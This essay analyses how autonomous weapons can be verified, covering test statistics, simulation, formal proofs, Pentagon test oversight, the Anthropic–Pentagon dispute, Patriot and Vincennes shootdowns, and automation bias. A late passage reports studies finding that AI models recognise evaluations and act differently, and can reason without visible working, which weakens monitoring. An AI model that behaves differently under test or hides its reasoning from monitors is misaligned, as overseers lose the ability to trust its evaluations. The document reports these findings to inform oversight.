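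In Wood's example of the command centre, a ban on targeting people could lead to several more civilian deaths if the guided bomb were the only alternative to the drone and the attack went ahead. But Wood's comparison leaves out soldiers who try to surrender. They would have no time to do so before a bomb hit, whereas a drone moving from room to room may meet people with their hands up, and the attacker would have to know beforehand that it would spare them.

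## Whether respect for constraints can be verified before use

An attacker has to rely on trials, simulations and proofs to know before launch what a weapon will spare. If the weapon has no link to its supervisor, nobody can correct a mistake after launch. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*.

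Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe a person's ability to override a machine as direct control, and trust in the machine's performance as "indirect" control. Once the loitering munition over the ten-kilometre box loses its radio link, its officer can no longer override it and has only indirect control.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers fly the munition n times and it never breaks a constraint. If its true violation rate is p per flight and the flights are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a clean record unlikely, and testers conventionally rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out, the 95 per cent upper limit, solves

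(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean flights | Upper limit on the violation rate | Expected violations in 1,000 releases at that limit | Time needed at ten flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 632 | Less than a day |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 | 3 days |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 1 month |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 months |
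| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 8 years |

If a munition completes 300 test flights without breaking a limit, its true violation rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, an army should expect ten violations in 1,000 releases. For a 90 per cent chance of no violations in 1,000 releases, the rate would have to be about 1 in 9,500. Testers would need about 28,400 flights without a violation to show that.

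A good weapon can also fail a test that allows no violations. If the munition's true violation rate is 1 in 10,000 flights, a tenth of the permitted 1 in 1,000, it still has about a one in four chance of breaking a limit during 2,995 flights. Testers could allow one violation, but they would then need about 4,740 flights to support the same upper limit on the violation rate. If they repair the fault, they cannot discard the bad flight and keep counting, because the earlier flights tested a different version.

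The formula leaves out what engineers already know about the design. If they judge that earlier evidence is equivalent to 2,000 clean flights, another 995 would be enough to support a rate of 1 in 1,000. But the result would depend heavily on whether 2,000 was a fair estimate.

Testers also have to notice the violations. If they miss one in five, 300 apparently clean flights support an upper limit of about 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal 2025, recommends better tools for reconstructing what actually happened in a trial. (DOT&E stands for Director, Operational Test and Evaluation.)

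### When trials are not independent or representative

Testers might make those 300 flights in one valley over three days. If the classifier's errors depend on the weather, and the weather changes little within each day, the testers have sampled the weather only three times. Three days without an error rule out only a classifier that errs on more than 63 per cent of days.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that a fault in one autonomous weapon may exist in every other weapon of its type, so that large numbers fail at the same time. Suppose an army releases fifty munitions a day and the average violation rate is 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, it will see about one violation every 20 days. If they all come from a shared fault that appears on one day in 1,000, there may be no violations for years, and then all fifty munitions will fail on the same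 day. After two years without a violation, a commander could easily conclude that the weapon with the shared fault is much safer.

Trials are representative if they cover the conditions of use in the right proportions. Suppose the munition has made 2,995 clean flights, but only 60 in snow. The whole record supports an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, while the snow flights support only about 1 in 20. If the enemy chooses to move its tanks when it snows, the officer needs the limit for snow.

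Testing every combination of conditions would take far too long. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three levels of jamming make 60 combinations. At 2,995 flights each, that is almost 180,000 flights, or 49 years at ten a day. Testers can test fewer combinations where they have good reason to think that conditions do not interact, for example that jamming affects navigation but not the classifier. They need some understanding of the weapon to know this, so testing depends more on understanding than the reliability view suggests.

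Test ranges also have trouble imitating an enemy. DOT&E says they need more jammers of more kinds, and stand-ins for enemy vehicles with realistic camouflage and decoys. Testers cannot put civilians in the search area and let the munition select its targets.

Tests in which a team plays the enemy and tries hard to deceive the munition would provide better evidence than thousands of routine flights. But if the team fails, no formula can convert that result into how often the munition would violate its constraints against an enemy who tries a different deception. Scharre concludes that testing and better design can reduce the risk of accidents in complex systems but never remove it.

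### What simulation can add

A simulator can fly the munition a million times without using fuel or endangering anyone. It can also create situations that no test range can. The Pentagon's Joint Simulation Environment let testers fly the F-35 fighter against dense enemy defences that they could not reproduce in the open air, and DOT&E considered the simulator critical to testing the aircraft adequately.

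A million simulated flights without a violation put an upper limit of about 3 in a million on the violation rate, but only for the simulated munition in the simulated world. Suppose that 1 real flight in 200 meets smoke from burning tyres, which the simulator leaves out. If the munition always violates its constraints in that smoke, its real violation rate is 0.5 per cent, and further simulated flights will not reveal it. To show that fewer than 1 real flight in 200 meets conditions outside the simulator, testers would have to check at least 598 real flights against it and find none that do. Simulation can therefore reduce the number of live trials needed but not eliminate them.

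The gap between simulation and reality is widest for the enemy's equipment. According to DOT&E, rivals develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them, and recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two validated threat models for operational testing. For autonomous systems, the office recommends a "credible synthetic range" that can connect a weapon's real hardware and software to simulated surroundings. Tests on such a range would show if a munition's computer responds too slowly, which a purely mathematical model might miss. The tests would still depend on realistic images of snow, smoke and decoys.

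Simulation is more reliable for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur. Software can search thousands of combinations of sun angle, vehicle colour and approach path for one that makes the classifier label a bus as a tank. Testers can then recreate those conditions with a real bus. If the error recurs, they have found a real fault, even if the simulator predicts poorly how often it occurs. If the search finds nothing, the reliability of that result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

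### What engineers can prove

In formal verification, engineers describe a program as a set of states and rules, then prove that no sequence of events leads to a forbidden state. The proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including those nobody has tested. The munition's strike counter is simple enough to check by hand. Let c be the number of strikes made. The runtime monitor, the separate component that can block a strike, allows a release only if c is 0 or 1, and every release adds 1 to c.

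1. At launch, c is 0.
2. Suppose that at some moment c is no more than 2. If there is no release, c stays the same. If there is one, c must have been 0 or 1, so it becomes 1 or 2.
3. Therefore c never exceeds 2, however long the flight lasts and whatever the classifier reports.

A proof can show that the monitor will never allow more than two releases on any possible flight, which no number of test flights could establish. The proof applies to the real munition only if the monitor alone can trigger a release, each command drops only one warhead, and the count of releases survives a restart. If a brief power cut reset the count to zero after the first strike, the monitor would allow two more. Engineers can test these assumptions by cutting the power when the count is most likely to be lost and by trying to trigger a release from other parts of the software.

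Proving that the munition will stay inside the box takes more assumptions. To prove that turning back 200 metres from the edge is always enough, engineers might assume that the air is still, that the position estimate is never wrong by more than 15 metres, and that the monitor checks the estimate every half second. The munition then needs at most 195 metres: 160 to turn, 20 flown between checks and 15 for the position error. If false satellite signals cause a larger error, the proof is still valid, but it no longer guarantees that the munition will stay inside the box.

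Engineers cannot give the same kind of proof that the classifier will accept only armoured vehicles. They would need an exact definition of which infrared images show armoured vehicles, and if they had one, they would not need to train a neural network. They cannot check every possible image either. Even for images of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

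For some networks, engineers can prove the narrower property that small changes to the pixels of a particular image will not alter its label. This protects against some kinds of tampering, but it does not cover a new viewing angle or show that the original label was right. If the network has labelled a harvester as a tank, the proof means that it will also mislabel nearly identical images.

Engineers can also have a monitor apply a simple rule after the classifier, such as blocking any strike on an object less than five metres long. This would spare most cars if the measurement was accurate, but protecting buses and harvesters would still depend on the classifier.

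### After an update

Test results are direct evidence only about the version that testers flew. If the munition gets a new classifier every month and testers manage ten flights a day, they will fly each version only about 300 times. Even if none of those flights violates a constraint, live trials of that version alone cannot support an upper limit on the violation rate much below 1 per cent.

Testers can carry over some of the old evidence by replaying recordings. If the old and new classifiers give the same label to each of 30,000 recorded vehicles, they should disagree on no more than about 1 in 10,000 similar vehicles. But the munition may inspect 60 vehicles in a flight, so the update could still raise the violation rate per flight by as much as 0.6 percentage points. Replays are most reassuring when an update changes very little, but developers usually update a classifier to change some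 of its answers.

The F-35 shows that test resources can fall behind software even in a large programme. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E predicted too few test aircraft to fly in representative formations. DOT&E also called it unacceptable that the programme had contracted for only one more delivery of the F-35's simulator version after the next year's software release. Richards, in *Prototype Warfare*, sees a similar mismatch in autonomous ships, whose software changes too quickly for the Pentagon's process for buying them to keep up.

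A weapon that learns in use can change without a new software release. *Homeland Security News Wire* points out that certification covers a system at a particular time and under specified conditions, and may become less certain when an adaptive weapon meets new conditions. An enemy can also influence what the weapon learns, for example by repeatedly showing it misleading vehicles. Fifty munitions that were identical at launch could then each become a different, untested version.

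Developers can avoid this by freezing the software during flight, collecting data, retraining the classifier at base and testing it before the next mission. The system then adapts more slowly, but testers have a fixed version to examine. The article does not identify its Ukrainian cases as examples of learning in battle, and the Zaporizhzhia drone may well have carried fixed software.

### Military trials in 2025 and 2026

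Published accounts of recent American trials describe only a few flights or voyages, far fewer than the thousands needed to show that the violation rate is low. In 2025 an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, based on Reuters reporting, attributes both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

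The reports do not give the number of uneventful runs, so these accidents cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, but they do provide information about causes. Testing each company's software separately might not have exposed a fault in the connection between the programs, and testing the machines alone would not have revealed the human errors.

In December 2025 the Navy held only its second demonstration of AI-enabled autonomy for the drones meant to fly alongside its fighters, according to *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort* (Taylor, 2026). A demonstration can show that a technique works at least once, but it is weak evidence of how often the technique fails.

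Even conventional missiles get few live shots. FlightGlobal reports that only one of three test shots of the AARGM-ER, an American missile that homes in on radars, succeeded in fiscal 2025. One success in three is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. The first units are due to have the missile ready for use early in fiscal 2027, and the test office does not expect to begin the main operational tests until after that.

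Richards describes a larger experiment at sea, in which seven companies are testing autonomous ships that must travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves, carrying up to 25 tonnes of cargo. Each company that completes the trials will receive $15 million and can compete for production orders. Seven successes would be good evidence that industry can build such ships, but they could not be counted as seven trials of one design because the designs differ.

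Richards is more interested in whether the Navy's requirements describe the ship it needs. Sailors who use prototypes alongside destroyers may find that a requirement is wrong or that communications fail in a way nobody planned for. Such trials can reveal badly specified limits that testing against the written specification would not reveal.

### Fewer independent testers

While the Pentagon was trying to field autonomous weapons faster, it cut DOT&E, the office that independently checks whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). One of the two directorates that disappeared handled policy and emerging technologies. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office,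 which audits the government for Congress, shows that DOT&E was back up to 45 posts by January 2026. DOT&E oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025.

Some programmes were removed from the list because they had finished testing or had ended, so not every removal reduced scrutiny. The office's limited coverage of the Pentagon's faster route for buying weapons is more worrying. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programmes on that route, and its staff warned that the armed services could use the route to avoid legally required tests. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).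 GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault as a result.

Hegseth has defended faster fielding as a way to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument has some merit, because soldiers who wait years for a well-tested drone may die for lack of one. But it assumes that the two risks are separate. If a munition's classifier has an undiscovered fault, the risk the Pentagon accepted when buying the munition becomes an operational risk for the officer who releases it and the people in the target area.

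The office also lacks some of the skills it needs for AI. Its fiscal 2025 report calls for expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. A manual on testing such systems was already being prepared in fiscal 2024, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for that year. In December 2025, GAO recommended that test policies require repeated testing throughout development, including with digital twins (virtual copies of a weapon). The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

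Outsiders can now check less of this work. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of unclassified test reports from public view, saying that adversaries could use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of American weaknesses (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). Two Democratic lawmakers objected that publication helps ensure serious defects are fixed (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The security concern is a reasonable argument for withholding a list of the conditions that defeat a classifier, since an enemy could recreate them, but a less persuasive one for withholding the number of trials and who ran them.

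### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons became part of a contract dispute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to put technology it had bought to any lawful use. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, threatening a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

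Anthropic argued that AI models are not reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon replied that private companies should not constrain military action (The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026)). Both could be right, because a state may be entitled to decide how it fights even if the model it wants to use would break its constraints too often.

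The courts have not settled the question of reliability. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran at the time (The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*), although that does not mean Claude controlled autonomous weapons. In August, the same judge ruled the designation illegal, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one in a separate case about a different procurement rule (Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk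 Ban*).

The Washington ruling is relevant to updates because the majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military functions. But the California judge found that the Pentagon's risk assessment misunderstood how the technology works. Whoever is right about Anthropic, an army that tests one version of a model needs to know that the supplier cannot replace it with another without the army noticing.

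Advanced AI models, unlike the munition's simple classifier, may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In an OpenAI study, models voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated in 57 to 83.7 per cent of runs of one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the episodes of real use examined, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a weaker check. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down its working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems (凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026)). The institute's *Evidence & Trends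 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening. None of these were weapons tests, but if a weapon relied on such a model, trials without violations might not predict its behaviour in combat, even if the weather, terrain and targets were representative.

### Evidence for each constraint

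The evidence needed depends on which of the munition's limits is in question.

| Constraint | Evidence that would justify confidence | What would require new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | A proof of the timer's rule, with tests that stop, reset and falsify the clock | A change to the timer or its power supply |
| At most two strikes | A proof of the counter's rule, with tests of restarts and stray release commands, or only two warheads on board | A new release mechanism |
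| 10-by-10-kilometre box | A proof that the munition turns in time for a stated position error, with trials under jamming that stay within that error | Faster flight, stronger wind or a new kind of false signal |
| 200 metres from listed buildings | Similar evidence for the positions of both munition and target, with checks of the list on the ground | A protected building that opens or moves after the check |
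| Armoured vehicles only | Enough independent trials, in each set of conditions, to support a violation rate fixed beforehand | A classifier update or conditions outside the trials |

The same arithmetic applies to the list of buildings. If surveyors visit 300 randomly chosen hospitals, schools and shelters in the region and find all of them on the list, probably no more than about 1 per cent of all such buildings in the region are missing from it. That result could be out of date within days if people fleeing the fighting are opening new shelters.

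When testers check whether the munition attacks only armoured vehicles, the commander should state the acceptable error rate before seeing the results. Someone other than the manufacturer should choose the test conditions and keep them secret until the trial, so that developers can't tune the classifier to the test. The commander can also reduce the testing needed by restricting the conditions in which the munition may be used. If it may fly only over open fields in clear weather without jamming, testers need one set of 2,995 error-free flights instead of sixty sets, but they must also show that the officer can reliably tell when those conditions no longer hold.

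## Whether greater transparency improves supervisors' judgement

The display proposed for the loitering munition's officer is based on the assumption that supervisors who see more of what a weapon is doing will be better at judging when to rely on it. Crews using two advanced air defence systems nevertheless shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. Experiments testing this assumption have had mixed results.

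### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them as aircraft or one of several kinds of missile. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so in this mode it is an autonomous weapon with a supervisor on the loop.

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that this mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works in lower and more crowded airspace. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, during which crews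 used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to control each step.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

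The symbol showed the crew the software's classification but not its weaknesses. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The missing reply was also weak evidence. The battery could send requests in an encrypted mode, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the airmen had no cockpit warning of it.

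The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only through a radio relay and lacked the wider picture of nearby air traffic. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was newly trained, and its battery had hit an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, FlightGlobal reported. American investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and was not negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but listed those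 rules among the accident's contributing factors.

Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April the software reported an incoming ballistic missile near Karbala. Hawley attributes this track to electromagnetic interference and says no missile existed. The officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but it detected a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed the aircraft.

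In US Central Command's official summary, as given in a news report held by the AI Incident Database, two batteries each mistook the jet itself for a missile instead. In both accounts, nobody in the chain knew they were firing at an aircraft.

### What the Patriot inquiries found

Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied one Patriot battery, described operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real. Riggs says in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that some of the ballistic missiles displayed did not exist and others were American aircraft. Crews had a minute to resolve their doubts and few ways of doing so, which made those doubts of limited use.

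The Army already knew from operational tests that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, as Hawley (2007) explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and crew training and operating procedures did not cover it. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to track everything else in the air.

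The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, said Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, where crews engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to about one for every 20,000 friendly flights, but they made up two of the 11 engagements by American batteries, or 18 per cent. As with Trumbull's school buses, a low error rate produced a large share of wrong attacks because real targets were rare.

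The board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. A better display might well have saved the Tornado. If the screen had shown that the label was based on a broad flight profile and one unanswered request, and that nobody had tried the other identification mode, a crew trained to recognise false alarms would have had a reason to wait. A one-line warning that a ready launcher would fire in automatic mode might have been enough to save the F/A-18. But more detail about the supposed ballistic missile could have done harm, because its speed, course and predicted impact point would all have come from the same false track and made it look more convincing.

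The Army now accepts that the system can be wrong, and has changed its training to teach crews how to question a classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses had not become much longer, and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. In Hawley's judgement, an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. But Hawley also warns that a crew that insisted on checking every target during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed.

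### Correct data aboard the USS *Vincennes*

Unlike the Patriot crews, who acted on false classifications, the crew that shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988 misread correct data. The ship's Aegis combat system showed that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but the crew reported that it was descending and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the misreading to a choice made in the 1970s. The Aegis display gave an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. An operator who read 9,000 feet and, 20 seconds later, 9,700 had to remember both numbers and the interval to work out that the aircraft was climbing at 2,100 feet a minute. Operators had to make such comparisons in their heads, on paper or with a calculator, in the middle of a fight.

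Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued for an indicator of the rate of change. Managers replied that the screen had little room, that operators might get too much information, and that the radar's wide vertical beam could make the rate unreliable. Jaffe acknowledges that some of these objections were valid. The Navy reviewed the written specification in a single meeting of a few hours, so the people who would use the display had little chance to resolve the disagreement.

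Investigators put more weight on "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously read the evidence to fit. The crew of the *Vincennes* had been investigating reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships, so they had reason to expect an attack. Later researchers instead blamed information overload and awkward displays. Both explanations can be true, because expectations influence people more when the evidence is hard to read. An upward arrow beside the altitude would have made the aircraft's climb harder to mistake for a descent, even though the crew would still have expected an attack.

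Realistic tests might have exposed the problem. Three weeks after the shootdown, congressional auditors reported that crews in Aegis trials could work out roughly when a threat would appear, where it would come from and what type it would be. The auditors had finished their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight did not affect what they were told. Good results in those trials were weak evidence of how well a surprised crew would read the screen.

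In the report's terms, Aegis was transparent to its crew about the airliner's altitude but poorly legible. More data of the same kind would probably have made matters worse.

### Trust, workload, speed and rejected errors

A change to a display may affect how much people trust a machine, how hard they have to work, how fast they decide, and how often they reject its mistakes. Experiments can measure these four effects separately, which is hard to do from accidents. Rejecting the machine's mistakes matters most for a weapon's supervisor. Higher trust is an improvement only if the machine is reliable enough to justify it.

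Mercado and colleagues (2016) measured all four in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, an early test of the three-level transparency model. Participants played an operator directing several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first- and second-choice plan. Everyone completed eight missions with basic information about the plans, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with its projections and uncertainty added as well. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions.

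A participant who always accepted the agent's first choice would have been right in 15 of 24 missions, so an overall score could hide a failure to catch any errors. Participants given more information accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones. They also trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not measurably increase.

These results are encouraging, but they come from cases where the agent erred because it lacked information the participant had, such as new intelligence or a message about the commander's intent. Seeing the agent's reasoning let participants notice what it had left out. The munition's officer would be in the same position after learning that a clinic had opened since the building list was made, but an officer who has only a blurred image and the classifier's label has no information that the classifier lacks.

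*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), a review of experiments with automated agents, similarly found that transparency tended to improve people's grasp of the situation and their performance, without adding to mental workload, when they supervised an agent or responded to its proposals. Most such experiments take place in laboratories, where participants' mistakes kill nobody and the agent errs more often than an armed force would tolerate in a weapon. Frequent errors keep people alert, whereas a supervisor who has seen 500 sound strikes in a row has much less reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

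People's prior knowledge of AI also affects how they use its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first answer, some participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants also relied more on advice when the researchers described its source as highly competent.

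The participants were members of the public, not officers, and the experiment did not train anyone, so it cannot show that a course would move a person along the curve. But it suggests that brief familiarisation could be dangerous, because an hour's introduction that presented the munition's best test results might leave an officer more credulous than no introduction would.

Longer training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. Half the doctors were given recommendations with errors deliberately added to three of the six cases, and they scored 14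 percentage points lower than the other half. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and had more time to decide than a Patriot crew has.

### Explanations that make wrong advice persuasive

Showing people the reasons for a recommendation is a common remedy for automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical can increase misplaced trust, and so can ones that are too simple, particularly among less experienced people.

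An explanation can sound convincing whether or not the advice is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI assistant about as accurate as they were. The assistant improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer, correct or not.

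*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw how it weighted each feature. Those who saw the weights of a simple model were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at noticing large errors in its price predictions for unusual flats, apparently because the extra detail distracted them.

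This result casts doubt on the view that understanding a weapon is the best basis for trusting it. The participants understood the model better and could predict its output, but they still failed to correct it. Predicting that the munition will classify a hot, heavy vehicle as a tank is a different skill from noticing that the vehicle is actually a harvester.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Whether the AI explained itself or stated its confidence made no significant difference. An army that adds a supervisor to a well-tested classifier therefore can't assume that the pair will make fewer mistakes than the classifier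 alone.

Explanations help when they make checking easier. In five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes and an AI that proposed a way out (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*). People relied less on wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation made an error easy to spot. For the munition, a sharp image with the supposed turret outlined would meet this condition, because the officer can look inside the outline and see whether there is a turret. A list reading "tracks, turret, hot engine" would not, because it only repeats the classifier's conclusion.

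Another approach forces people to think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to commit to an answer first, some had to ask for the advice, and some had to wait for it. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they liked these designs least. Armed forces that choose displays based on operators' preferences could easily pick the one that helps operators catch the fewest errors.

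Similarly, an officer could record what a vehicle looks like before the classifier's label appears. A supervisor in combat may not have the seconds this takes, so it suits checks before release or a slow search better than a ten-second countdown.

### A warning that is usually wrong

A warning light takes less effort for a supervisor to use than an explanation, but its value depends on how rare errors are. Suppose a munition's software proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are wrong because the target is not an armoured vehicle. The light flags 90 per cent of the wrong strikes and 10 per cent of the right ones.

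| | Wrong strikes | Right strikes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No warning | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The warning appears 116 times and correctly flags 18 of the 20 wrong strikes. An engineer can truthfully say that it catches nine errors in ten, even though about 84 per cent of the warnings an officer sees are false.

The warning is still informative, because a flagged strike is almost 70 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. But most of the warnings are false. If each check takes 30 seconds, the officer will spend 58 minutes on checks, including 49 minutes on strikes that were right. Ten warnings in a row have nearly a one in five chance of all being false, and after such a run it would seem reasonable to the officer to ignore the next one.

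In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms had proved true. If the officer checked a random 16 per cent of the warnings, the checks would cover about three of the 18 wrong strikes that the software had flagged.

Cancelling every flagged strike would prevent 18 errors but also stop 98 sound strikes. Whether that is acceptable depends on the mission. It may be acceptable near a town, but soldiers under fire from those tanks would disagree. An officer who took a quick look at the live image could do better than cancelling all the flagged strikes or none. If the officer recognised 80 per cent of the flagged errors and wrongly cancelled 5 per cent of the flagged sound strikes, about 14 errors would be prevented and five sound strikes lost.

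Designers could make the warning stricter so that it appears less often. If it flagged only 1 per cent of right strikes and 60 per cent of wrong ones, it would appear about 22 times and be correct more than half the time, so officers would probably take it seriously. But it would miss eight wrong strikes instead of two. Nothing on the display would reveal those eight, and officers who had come to trust the warning might check unflagged strikes less carefully.

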